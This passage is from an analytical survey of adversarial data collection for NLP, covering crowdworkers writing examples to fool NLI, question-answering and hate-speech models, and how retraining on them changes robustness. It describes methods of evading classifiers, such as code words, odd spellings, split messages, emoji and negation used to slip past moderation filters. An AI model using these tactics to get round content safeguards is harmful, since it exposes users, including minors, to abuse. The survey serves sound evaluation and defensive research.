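Some of the ANLI test examples came from writers whose work was not in the training set. The fully trained RoBERTa scored 49.7 on these and 53.7 on the full test sets. The researchers call such differences negligible, but BERT and XLNet, a model with a different design, also scored three to five points lower on the new writers' examples. Those examples were not harder to begin with, since RoBERTa without any ANLI training scored 33.7 on them and 32.8 on the full test sets. Training on ANLI therefore added 16 points on the new writers' examples and 21 points on the full test sets. Most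 of the improvement carried over to new writers, but some of it probably came from familiarity with particular writers.

### Did the models use the context?

Like Gururangan and colleagues before them, Nie and colleagues trained a model on the hypotheses alone. They used RoBERTa and all the same datasets.

| | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context and hypothesis | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
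| Hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

Including the context raised scores by 24 points in round one, but by only 2.6 points in round two and 1.6 in round three. With test sets of about a thousand examples, differences as small as the last two could easily be due to chance.

A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored between 29 and 33 on the three ANLI rounds, so cues from those datasets were useless there. But RoBERTa scored 51.0, 42.6 and 41.5 after training on ANLI hypotheses alone. The writers must have left patterns of their own, perhaps by reusing tricks that had worked for a particular label. Nie and colleagues describe hypothesis-only performance as "slightly above chance", which understates a lead of 8 to 18 points. Wallace and colleagues also found that adversarial writing reduced such cues without removing them. In their two-label version of the task, hypothesis-only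 accuracy was 70% on data written against a regularly retrained target and 75% on standard data.

Nie and colleagues gave two possible reasons why RoBERTa did only slightly better with the context than without it. The test examples might be so difficult that the model could barely use the context and had to rely on the wording of the hypothesis. Or the training data might be too poor for the model to have learned the task properly.

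"Adversarial NLI" reports a check for bad training data. RoBERTa, trained on ANLI alone, scored about 86% on MNLI. BERT scored the same after training on SNLI and MNLI, which together have almost six times as many examples as ANLI and include text of the same kind as the test. The paper concludes that ANLI's training data was good and its tests were very hard.

This check is weaker than it sounds because RoBERTa is a better model than BERT. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 91% on MNLI and 93% on SNLI, compared with 86% and 84% for RoBERTa trained on ANLI. Still, other results support the paper's conclusion. A hypothesis-only model trained on ANLI scored just 52–55% on MNLI, so the full model's 86% means it learned from ANLI how to compare a hypothesis with a context, even though this seemed to help it little on rounds two and three.

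Later results also favour the view that the tests were hard. ALBERT, another relative of BERT, scored 58.6% and 53.4% on rounds two and three after training on the same data, according to the scores Nie and colleagues published with their code. These scores are 12 and 11 points higher than RoBERTa's from the hypotheses alone, so the contexts probably contained information that a better model could use. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021) found mixed evidence. When the researchers shuffled the words of the test examples, RoBERTa fell to 34–36% on all three rounds, which would be surprising if it were only spotting giveaway words. But RoBERTa still scored 40% and 41% on the unaltered tests of rounds two and three after training on data with every noun deleted.

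The near-tie may also partly reflect how the examples were selected. Those in rounds two and three were included because a RoBERTa model that was given the context got them wrong, whereas no writers were trying to fool the hypothesis-only model. The selection therefore lowers the full model's score much more directly than the hypothesis-only score, and some of the apparent failure to use the context may result from choosing RoBERTa as the target.

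## How does the strength of the target model change the data?

ANLI's later rounds used stronger target models than the first, but the researchers also changed the passages and the number of tries, so we can't tell from the results how the stronger targets affected the data. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) kept the task the same and varied the target model. They had crowdworkers write questions about SQuAD passages against three models of increasing strength, then compared the three sets of questions and what models learned from each.

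### One task, three targets

The weakest target was BiDAF, a neural network that predates BERT. It was trained mostly on SQuAD's own questions and answers, whereas BERT and RoBERTa were first trained on large amounts of general text. After training on SQuAD, BiDAF had an F1 score of 77.5 on its ordinary questions, BERT 90.3 and RoBERTa 93.6. All three models stayed fixed while people wrote questions to fool them.

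A writer read a passage, typed a question and highlighted the answer. The target model then marked its answer, and the software calculated the F1 score between the two spans. A score above 40% counted as a win for the model, and the writer had to try again. The low threshold stops writers from winning on trivial differences. If the writer highlights "New York" and the model marks "New York City", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 80%, so the model wins.

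The researchers kept only questions that fooled the target model, unlike in ANLI, where most of the training set consists of failed attempts. For each target they collected 10,000 training questions, 1,000 development questions and 1,000 test questions, or 36,000 in all, for about $27,000. They also read a sample of each worker's tasks. For a worker who had completed n tasks, they read 5 log₁₀(n) + 1, rounded down, which is 6 of the first 10 and 11 of the first 100. They discarded all the work of the 99 people whose success rate in these checks fell below 80%.

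Development and test questions also had to be answerable. Three verifiers tried to answer each question, and it stayed in the dataset if at least one of their answers matched the writer's. The researchers did not check training questions individually, but they dropped all questions from any worker who had fewer than half of their checked questions pass.

### How the questions changed

| | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
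|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate before the answerability check | – | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Questions that passed the check | – | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Human F1 on the test set | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
| Longest run of words shared with the passage | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Words per answer | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Stronger targets were harder to fool. Workers spent about nine minutes on a task of up to five questions against BiDAF, and eleven or twelve minutes against the other two models.

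The drop in shared words, by contrast, came mostly from having any model to beat, and the strength of the model made little further difference. Even that first drop may be partly due to the interface's advice not to reuse words from the passage.

The researchers labelled 100 questions from each set by the kinds of reasoning they required. For 57% of the SQuAD questions, the passage stated the answer in almost the same words as the question. This was true of only 8% in the BiDAF set, where writers paraphrased more and relied more on outside knowledge. For example, one passage lists the cast of the film *Stormy Monday*, and the question asks which musician appeared in it. The reader has to know that Sting is a musician and that the other actors listed are not. Questions that needed outside knowledge or several steps of inference became more common as the target got stronger.

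Some changes reflected the weaknesses of a particular target. Comparisons, such as which of two people took office earlier, made up 11% of the questions written to fool BiDAF, but only 1% of those for BERT and 3% of those for RoBERTa. BiDAF was probably bad at comparisons. After training on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions, it had an F1 of 9 on DROP, compared with 29 for BERT and 39 for RoBERTa, and 60% of the questions sampled from DROP involve comparison. Writers would have found that comparisons often fooled BiDAF, and they had less reason to keep using them against RoBERTa.

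### Harder questions or more mistakes?

The falling pass rate could mean that people found the questions harder, or that more of the questions were faulty. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that it's difficult to tell these apart. But a stronger target should increase the share of faulty questions, because a question with a wrong reference answer "fools" a good model as easily as a bad one, while a sound question fools the good model less often. Suppose that 5% of all attempts contain a mistake of this kind, whichever model is the target. If 60% of attempts fool the model, mistakes make up a twelfth of the questions kept. If only 20% do, mistakes make up a quarter.

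The figures from the study fit this explanation surprisingly well. Multiplying each fooling rate by the share of questions that failed the check gives 7.2% of attempts for BiDAF, 6.9% for BERT and 7.6% for RoBERTa. Writers seem to have produced unanswerable questions at about the same rate whichever model they faced. (This is only a rough calculation, since the check covered just the development and test questions.)

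The questions also seem to have become harder. Human F1 was almost five points lower on the RoBERTa test set than on the BiDAF test set, even though the researchers had already removed the questions that failed the check from both. These scores came from one randomly chosen verifier per question, and experts might have scored higher. Writing questions to fool a model doesn't always make them harder for people. Quizbowl players found the adversarial questions collected by Wallace and colleagues no harder than ordinary ones, but experienced hobbyists wrote those questions.

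### Learning from a weaker model's mistakes

If data written against an old model were useless for training a newer one, researchers would have to start again every time models improved. To test this, Bartolo and colleagues trained each model on 10,000 questions from one source at a time. They took the ordinary questions from the same SQuAD passages, so that neither the amount of data nor the choice of passages could explain the differences. These are RoBERTa's F1 scores, averaged over ten training runs:

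| Training questions | SQuAD test | BiDAF test | BERT test | RoBERTa test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| 10,000 against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| 10,000 against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

On questions written to fool RoBERTa (the last column), RoBERTa's score rose by 17.8 points after training on questions written against the much weaker BiDAF, and by 18.9 points after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself. The 1.1-point difference is smaller than the usual variation between training runs.

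The BiDAF questions were also the best training data for the BiDAF and BERT tests, and they lowered scores on ordinary SQuAD questions the least. BERT's results were similar. On the questions written to fool it, BERT even scored slightly higher after training on the BiDAF set (48.8) than after training on the BERT set (47.9), though a gap that small could be chance.

A likely reason is that even to fool BiDAF, writers had to avoid the easiest questions, which repeat what the passage says, so the BiDAF set already contained plenty of paraphrase and inference. RoBERTa could answer many of these questions before training on any adversarial data, but training on them still helped it with the ones it couldn't answer.

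Some of the improvement may have come from learning how these crowdworkers wrote, since the test questions came from the same kind of source as the training questions. Bartolo and colleagues therefore also tested the models on suitable questions from two other datasets. RoBERTa scored 39.4 F1 on DROP after ordinary training and 55.4 after training on the BiDAF set. But DROP's creators had also used BiDAF as a target, so DROP is another adversarial test, and it has many comparison questions.

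NaturalQuestions is a better check because it contains real questions that people typed into Google. On it, RoBERTa scored 62.8 after training on ordinary SQuAD questions, and 66.9, 63.6 and 61.6 after training on the BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa sets, respectively. BERT scored 68.2 after SQuAD training, and 69.8, 65.7 and 62.4 after training on the same three sets. The BiDAF set was therefore at least as useful as SQuAD for answering real queries, but the large gains appeared only on adversarial tests. The study also can't isolate the effect of having a target model, because SQuAD had different writers and instructions. A later randomized comparison by Kaushik and colleagues avoided this problem.

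### Mixing ordinary questions back in

RoBERTa's score on SQuAD fell steadily as its training data was collected against stronger target models, from 82.8 with no target to 72.1 with RoBERTa as the target. Bartolo and colleagues point out that SQuAD can be seen as adversarial data collected against a model that is always wrong, so that no question is filtered out. A stronger target answers more questions correctly, and because those are discarded, the remaining questions resemble SQuAD less.

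When the researchers added each adversarial set to the full SQuAD training set of about 88,000 questions, the loss disappeared. RoBERTa's F1 scores were now as follows:

| Training questions | SQuAD test | BiDAF test | BERT test | RoBERTa test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| plus 10,000 against BiDAF | 86.7 | 69.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 |
| plus 10,000 against BERT | 86.7 | 70.1 | 59.0 | 43.7 |
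| plus 10,000 against RoBERTa | 86.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.9 |
| plus all three sets | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |

The larger amount of data doesn't explain these gains. Training on 88,000 ordinary questions instead of 10,000 raised RoBERTa's score on the hardest test by less than five points, while adding 10,000 questions written to fool RoBERTa raised it by another 19.

Mixing also changed which adversarial set was best. The BiDAF set was usually the best training data on its own, but the RoBERTa set had a small lead on all three adversarial tests when each set was combined with SQuAD. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the RoBERTa set overfits, learning peculiarities of those examples that don't apply elsewhere, and that ordinary questions counteract this. Faulty questions probably contributed to the RoBERTa set's poor results without mixing, since its training data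 is likely to contain the most of them. They can't be the whole explanation, because a set that was only noisier would not have become the best of the three once SQuAD was added.

A strong target model seems to produce slightly better data for someone who already has plenty of ordinary examples, but a weaker target is the safer choice for someone who has only the adversarial set. The evidence comes from one task and three models, two of which are closely related.

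Weak targets have a clearer disadvantage when the questions are used as a test. After training on all the data combined, RoBERTa scored 74.1 on the questions written to fool BiDAF, the weaker model, which is not far below the human score of 78.5. On the questions written to fool RoBERTa, it was still 21 points behind people.

### Why BiDAF could not learn from its own errors

BiDAF did worse after training on 10,000 questions that had fooled it than after training on ordinary questions. It scored 11.6 instead of 15.7 on the BiDAF test, and 20.9 instead of 54.3 on SQuAD.

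Part of the problem was that BiDAF needed far more examples than the other models. With 10,000 SQuAD questions, it scored about 28 points below BERT on the SQuAD test, and the full training set cut that gap to 17. But training BiDAF on the full SQuAD set plus the questions that had fooled it didn't help much either. It scored three points higher on the BiDAF test than with SQuAD alone, while BERT and RoBERTa each gained 18 or 19 points on the tests written against them.

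Bartolo and colleagues conclude that there is an inherent limit to what BiDAF can learn from such data. This is plausible given what the questions require. BERT and RoBERTa had probably been pretrained on text about Sting and on many ways of phrasing the same idea, so the adversarial questions could teach them to apply that knowledge. BiDAF would have had to learn it from the questions themselves, and a question about one musician is little help in answering a question about another. A larger adversarial set might have helped, but the largest one BiDAF trained on had only 30,000 questions.

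### Errors that belong to one trained copy

Each target in the study was a single trained copy of its model. To find out how much this mattered, Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model ten times on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random seed. They then tested the new copies on the questions that the original copy had got wrong.

| | Original copy, exact match | New copies, exact match | New copies, F1 |
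|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0.0% | 10.7% | 20.4 |
| BERT | 0.0% | 19.7% | 30.1 |
| RoBERTa | 0.0% | 15.7% | 25.8 |

New copies of BERT, trained on the same data as the copy that missed every development question, answered an average of 19.7% of those questions exactly right. The earlier copy's mistakes were therefore partly due to chance in its training run.

The share of questions that depend on the seed could be much larger than 19.7%. For example, writers might come up with 30 questions that every copy of the model gets wrong and 40 that half of all copies get wrong. If the target misses all of the first group and 20 of the second, the researchers keep 50 questions. A new copy will answer about 10 of these correctly, or 20%, but copies disagree on 20 of the 50, or 40%.

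To interpret an improvement on an adversarial test, researchers need to compare the retrained model with new copies of the old one, as Bartolo and colleagues did. The original RoBERTa scored 5.9 on their RoBERTa test set, where partly correct answers earn some credit. New copies trained with different seeds and no adversarial questions scored 26.7, and a RoBERTa trained on SQuAD plus the questions written to fool the original scored 45.9. About half of the 40-point gain therefore came from changing the seed.

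They suggest using an ensemble, or group of models, as the target so that the data depends less on one copy. The benefit depends on the rule for beating the ensemble. If writers in the example had to fool three copies at once, only about 5 of the 40 inconsistent questions would be kept, and a new copy would get about 7% of the final set right. The same amount of writing would also produce 35 questions instead of 50. In ANLI's approach, one randomly chosen copy answers each attempt. This would still let 20 of the inconsistent questions through, though it makes one copy's quirks harder to exploit repeatedly.

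An ensemble of copies of one kind of model can't remove errors typical of that kind. After both models were trained on all the data combined, BERT scored higher than RoBERTa on test questions chosen to fool RoBERTa (54.2 against 52.7), while RoBERTa scored higher on those chosen to fool BERT (65.1 against 62.2). Such tests put the model they target at a disadvantage, so they are unreliable for ranking the two.

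### Would large language models give the same results?

Nobody appears to have repeated the three-target comparison with large language models. The 40% rule would not work well for these models because they tend to answer in their own words instead of marking a span. If the reference answer is "gravity" and a model writes "precipitation falls because of gravity", its F1 score is 0.33, which is below the threshold, so the writer wins even though the model answered correctly. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, compared F1 with human judgements of 1,288 answers from eight language models and found an average correlation of 0.40. When the best language model judge was used instead of F1, the correlation with human judgements was 0.85.

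The closest recent project, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), is a test set. Experts wrote difficult academic questions and tried them on several leading models of the time, with another model judging the answers. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, and all but one had to get a multiple-choice question wrong. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts met this standard, and 2,500 questions passed the later reviews.

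Four of the models that had served as targets scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the completed exam. This resembles the reseeding result, except that these models had not been retrained. Phan and colleagues attribute the scores to randomness in how the models produce answers, which can make a model miss a question once and get it right the next time. The rule for multiple-choice questions also let through some that one model had answered correctly. The scores are well below the 11–20% that Bartolo and colleagues got from new copies, as one would expect when writers have to beat several models, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

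Faulty questions are a problem here too. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a later review of the exam that confirmed 668 questions as correct and revised another 1,143. Eight language models scored 7–10 points higher on average on the revised version. Fewer than a fifth of attempts succeeded, so even a low rate of mistakes among the original submissions would have left many faulty questions in the final set.

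Data written against one language model may well be useful for another, because their errors overlap a great deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. If so, a target made up of several strong models has less varied errors than one might expect.

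However, different models' mistakes overlap only partly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Keeping only the questions that every model got wrong would have left fewer than 2% of them.

Some evidence suggests that questions written against weak models can also remain difficult for much stronger ones. For *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024), Sung, Gor and colleagues held a competition in 2023 in which trivia experts wrote questions to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and T5, another small language model. Editors and expert players then removed poor questions, leaving 182. Using a statistical model from educational testing, the researchers estimated how likely people and language models of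 above-average skill were to answer each question correctly. People were ahead by 17 percentage points, even though the ten language models included GPT-4 and others released up to 2024. People were also ahead by 9 points on the Quizbowl questions from 2018, but the models were ahead on a set of adversarial fact-checking claims. Sung and colleagues used these questions only for testing, so it is still unknown whether a modern language model would learn as much from a weaker model's mistakes as RoBERTa did from BiDAF's.

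## Can repeated attack and repair harden detectors of abusive language?

Researchers ask people to write examples that fool NLI or question answering models, but people try to fool detectors of abusive language without being asked. *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (2017) describes Twitter users who replaced the names of the groups they attacked with innocuous words to get around the site's rules. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) collected about two million chat messages from Roblox, a gaming platform with many underage users, and closely examined 94 people whose messages the filter had caught. These users split messages over several lines, switched to code words and odd spellings, and tested what the filter would let through. Because the filter masks blocked words in the chat, users could learn from each failure, much as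 a crowdworker learns from a target model's answers.

Training a detector on deliberate evasion therefore prepares it for attempts it will face in use. But most posts come from people who aren't trying to evade it, and blocking their harmless messages is also a failure.

### Three rounds of attack and repair

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) restored the repair phase that the 2017 language contest had left out. The first target was a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about a tenth of which were offensive. Crowdworkers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the model would mark as safe. They could earn up to five points, with two tries for each, but the points had no cash value.

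The researchers ran three rounds, retraining the model after collecting 1,000 successful messages in each. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original model and the latest one. For comparison, crowdworkers also wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a model. The researchers then added nine harmless messages from friendly small talk for every offensive one.

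The table gives F1 for the offensive class. Every model had also trained on the Wikipedia comments.

| Test set | Original model | Plus all standard data | Plus adversarial round one | Plus rounds one and two | Plus all three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Standard messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial round one | (0) | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
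| Adversarial round two | (0) | 31.8 | (0) | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial round three | (0) | 13.7 | 32.1 | (0) | 59.9 |
| All adversarial rounds | (0) | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |

The bracketed scores are zero by construction, because each of those tests consists of messages chosen to fool the model being scored. These zeros also lower the combined scores of the two intermediate models, so the fair comparison in the last row is between the final adversarial model (67.6) and the model trained on the same number of standard examples (41.8).

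The final model had trained on messages from the same rounds as the test. A more demanding comparison uses the models with only 1,000 extra offensive messages, split between training and testing. The model that had seen only the first adversarial round caught 22 of the 100 offensive test messages from round three, while its standard counterpart caught 7, so some of what the first-round model learned carried over to attacks written two rounds later. The second-round model had trained on all the same data and more, but it missed all 100 because the test used only messages that had fooled it. Some of its errors were probably peculiar to that trained copy, as with the reseeded question answering models.

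### Did people find the models harder to fool?

Dinan and colleagues also recorded how each of the writers' messages fared against both the original model, which stayed fixed, and the one that changed. This gives a comparison that ANLI lacked, and it doesn't depend on a test set made of the target models' errors.

| | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers' average score out of 5 | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.60 |
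| Messages that got past the original model | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Messages that got past the latest model | 74% | 32% | 19% |

Slightly more of the writers' messages got past the original model, whereas fewer would have if the writers had become less skilled or less motivated. This is good evidence that retraining made the detector harder to fool for people who could see its answers and adapt. However, the paper describes two workers checking the harmless messages but no check of the offensive ones, so some messages counted as successes may be ones that few people would find offensive.

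The attacks also came to use less profanity and more negation. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the standard messages but only 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.2% of those in the three adversarial rounds, while the word "not" rose from 2.8% to 5.8%, 5.5% and 9.8%. Annotators also read 100 standard messages and 100 from the first adversarial round without knowing which were which. They found negation in 12 of the standard messages and 23 of the adversarial ones, figurative language in 11 and 19, and a need for knowledge of the world in 8 and 14. The differences in figurative language and world knowledge could be due to chance, and nobody repeated the reading for later rounds. As with the questions written to fool BiDAF, much of the change came from having people try to fool a model at all.

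A change of format made the hardened model easier to fool. In a fourth round, writers saw part of a conversation and wrote the next reply. Some replies are harmful only in context, such as an encouraging "yes" to someone who has just asked whether to hurt themselves. Although writers faced the model hardened by all three earlier rounds, their average score rose from 1.60 to 2.89. (The paper also reports that 77% of the replies got past both models, which is too high to fit that score, but either figure means the task had become easier.) After training on such replies, a BERT model reached an F1 of 59.0 when it saw only the reply and 66.4 when it also saw the conversation, marked off as a separate segment.

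### The cost in false alarms

The score on Wikipedia comments drops from 83.3 to 78.0 because the final adversarial model wrongly flags more harmless comments, even though it catches more offensive ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are offensive. At the precision and recall that Dinan and colleagues report, the original model would catch about 82 of them and wrongly flag 14 harmless comments. The final adversarial model would catch 86 and wrongly flag 35. The model trained on standard data would do about as well as the original, catching 82 and wrongly flagging 18.

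This is to be expected, because writers disguised offensive messages as harmless ones but nobody wrote harmless messages that looked offensive. Small talk about hobbies gave the model little practice with difficult cases. The researchers also set each model's cutoff using messages of the kind it had trained on, so a lower cutoff may explain some of the extra false alarms.

### Adding harmless look-alikes

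In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had people try to fool a model with both hateful text it would miss and non-hateful text it would flag. The model's task was narrower, to detect only hate, meaning abuse aimed at group characteristics such as religion or ethnic origin. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. The target was a RoBERTa model, first trained on 11 existing datasets and then retrained after each round.

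From the second round on, half of the entries came from contrast pairs. Annotators changed an existing entry just enough to reverse its label, for example by redirecting an attack from an ethnic group to the local council. A model can't label both versions correctly by reacting to the words they share. In round two, annotators also worked from a list of known tricks, which included hostile statements in positive language and harmless statements that quote hate to oppose it. In the last two rounds, they based their entries on real material from hateful websites.

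| Entries that fooled the target | Round one | Round two | Round three | Round four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless entries | 64.6% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 23.7% |
| Hateful entries | 49.2% | 29.7% | 35.1% | 31.7% |
| All entries | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |

(The paper's text swaps the first two rows, but only this order fits the overall rates.) Errors on harmless entries fell the most. But the study had no fixed model for comparison, and the instructions changed as the annotators gained experience.

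The round-four test set allows a clearer comparison, since none of the four target models had trained on that round. F1, averaged over the two classes, was 60.9 for the original model and did not change after one round of repair. It rose to 74.8 after training on round two and to 76.0 after round three. Almost all of the improvement came with round two, which introduced both contrast pairs and the list of tricks, but the results don't show how much each contributed.

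Annotators also agreed less as the material became subtler. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, fell from 0.82 in round two to 0.55 and 0.52 in the last two rounds. Some of the remaining "errors" are probably entries on which people disagree.

Vidgen and colleagues then tested their models on HateCheck, a separate suite of 3,728 short messages covering 18 kinds of hateful statement and 11 kinds of harmless one. Accuracy rose from 60% for the original model to 95% for the last target. After the first round of repair, the model classified 91% of hateful messages correctly but only 67% of harmless ones, a lower score on harmless text than the original model's. The last target classified 95% of hateful messages and 93% of harmless ones correctly. Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity detector, scored 90% on hateful messages and 48%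 on harmless ones.

HateCheck wasn't used in the data collection, but it isn't fully independent of it. The list of tricks covered many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests for, and two of the researchers had helped create HateCheck. As Vidgen and colleagues point out, passing such a test shows only that a model lacks particular weaknesses.

### Emoji as a new line of attack

*Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) continued those four rounds with three more, in which every entry had to contain an emoji. Ten trained annotators wrote 5,912 entries, half of them edited to reverse the label. Two other annotators checked each entry, and an expert settled disagreements.

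The detector's existing training had not prepared it for abuse containing emoji. The share of original entries that fooled it rose by 35 percentage points, to over 60%, then fell by 24 points after one round of retraining and by one more after the next. F1 on the emoji test set rose from 0.49 to 0.77 after the first round, which added about 2,000 examples, and did not improve in later rounds. F1 on the older text-only tests fell by at most 0.01.

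The researchers had also built a separate suite of 3,930 test messages, with different annotators checking the labels. Accuracy on it rose from 78% to 88% after one round and was 87% after three. On the harmless messages it rose from 80% to between 82% and 85%, so the detector did not improve just by flagging more messages. But after the first emoji round, the detector still labelled as hateful more than half of a set of neutral sentences such as "My new manager is a woman".

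### Did the gains reach real posts?

Annotators invented the entries in all of these datasets, and the test suites are mostly invented too. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, used real tweets to test the contrast pairs. They trained one BERT model on unedited entries from *Learning from the Worst* and another on a mixture of unedited and edited entries. On tweets that mention group identities, including the edited entries reduced the share of hateful tweets missed from 44% to 24%, but raised the share of harmless tweets wrongly flagged from 36% to 43%. On HateCheck, false alarms fell from 24% to 8%, so testing on HateCheck alone would have hidden the increase on real tweets.

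In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled random samples of all tweets posted on one day in September 2022. They scored models by average precision, which is high when a model ranks hateful posts above harmless ones. The last target model from *Learning from the Worst* scored 98.7 on HateCheck and 4.2 on the English tweets.

That collapse looks worse than it is because hate is much rarer in the tweets. A random ranking would score about 69 on HateCheck, where 69% of messages are hateful, and about 0.4 on the tweets, where 0.4% are. As with the web pages in Beat the Machine, a detector raises many false alarms for each hateful message it catches when hate is rare. Among 20,000 tweets, even a detector that kept its HateCheck accuracy of 95% on hateful messages and 93% on the rest would catch 76 of the 80 hateful tweets and wrongly flag about 1,400 others.

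Comparing models on the same tweets avoids this problem, but the adversarially trained model still does poorly. It had beaten Perspective on HateCheck, 98.7 to 95.1, but lost to it on English tweets, 4.2 to 10.1, and on tweets from the United States, 3.1 to 12.3. Two other public models also beat it on the English sample. Different definitions of hate may partly explain this. Tonneau and colleagues counted attacks on political groups as hate, and these were common in English, but Vidgen and colleagues did not include political groups among the identities they gave their annotators.

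*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes a German dataset of 10,996 examples, collected over four rounds in which annotators received suggested examples to check or build on. Training on it raised scores by 18–20 points on its own test set and on HateCheck. On the random German tweets, the resulting model scored 19.3, about the same as Perspective's 18.8, while the next best public model scored 8.5. Adversarial collection can therefore produce a detector that is competitive on real posts, but a high score on a test suite is a poor predictor of how well a detector will do on them.

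### Recent moderation systems

Both kinds of error persist in commercial products. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five moderation services and found that they missed coded hate while flagging reclaimed slurs and replies that oppose hate. According to *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's newer moderation model resists most automated attacks better than its predecessor, but several attacks still often succeed, and the improvement may not extend to hate speech generated in a different way.

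Retraining on attacks is not always the best repair. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) studied small machine-made changes to toxic text. Switching off a single component of the network worked at least as well as training on altered examples on one dataset, but adding training data worked better on another.

Large language models still need some kind of repair. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, found that about 80% of harmful Chinese posts got past leading models after repeated machine rewriting. Fine-tuning smaller models on a fixed set of moderation data made little difference. They did not test whether retraining on the successful rewrites would help, or measure how many harmless posts the models would block.

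## Do the trained models become robust, or do their failures move?

The hate detector in *Learning from the Worst* became harder to fool and did very well on HateCheck, yet it ranked real tweets less accurately than Perspective did. These results are compatible, because "robust" can mean at least three things:

- The model resists the same kind of attack. To test this, researchers hold back some of the examples that writers produced and see how the retrained model does on them.
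- The model resists new human attacks. Here people have to attack the retrained model itself, so that they can look for whatever weaknesses it still has.
- The model does better on ordinary data from elsewhere, written by people who weren't trying to fool anything.

Most published gains, including the 20–25 points on ANLI's own tests, were measured on the same kind of attack used to collect the training data. The best evidence on new attacks comes from the studies by Dinan and colleagues and by Wallace and colleagues, which both compared a retrained model with a fixed one. In both studies, the retrained model became harder to fool and the fixed one did not.

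Retraining helps, but it's less clear that the examples had to be adversarial. Wallace and colleagues also collected standard examples, but nobody attacked the model trained on those, so that model might also have become harder to fool.

Ordinary data is the hardest case, because choosing examples by whether they fool a model changes what the training set contains.

### What selection does to the data

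Suppose that 90% of the inputs a model receives are of type A, where it makes errors 5% of the time, and 10% are of type B, where it makes errors 50% of the time. Out of 1,000 inputs, it gets 45 of type A and 50 of type B wrong. Type B therefore makes up 50/95, or 53%, of a dataset that contains only the model's errors, although it makes up just 10% of the inputs. In general, if p is how common a type is and e is the model's error rate on it, then

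share of B among the errors = p(B)e(B) / [p(A)e(A) + p(B)e(B)]

Now suppose that training on these errors cuts the error rate on type B from 50% to 25% but raises it on type A from 5% to 8%. Out of 1,000 ordinary inputs, the model now gets 97 wrong (72 of type A and 25 of type B), two more than before. But on a test with the same mix of types as the fooling set, the error rate falls from 29% to 17%. The 29% is for a fresh copy of the old model, assuming that its errors within each type are random.

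The two measures differ because they weight the same mistakes differently. On ordinary inputs, a one-point rise in error on type A cancels out a nine-point drop in error on type B. On the fooling set, it cancels out a drop of only about one point.

Writers can skew the data further. If they notice that type B often fools the model and devote half their attempts to it, it will make up 91% of their successes. The distortion therefore comes both from what people choose to write and from discarding the attempts that fail.

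A model that has plenty of type A examples from another source, however, may learn type B without getting worse on type A. Kaushik and colleagues note that no method can guarantee robustness to arbitrary changes in the data. Researchers usually assume, as in this example, that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. Experiments are needed to show whether a model gains or loses overall under that assumption.

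### A randomized comparison

Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA (another model of the same generation), or questions with no model present. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage. Workers trying to fool a model also earned a bonus for each question that succeeded. Both models had been fine-tuned on 23,100 questions from NaturalQuestions, a collection of real Google queries, and were not updated during the study.

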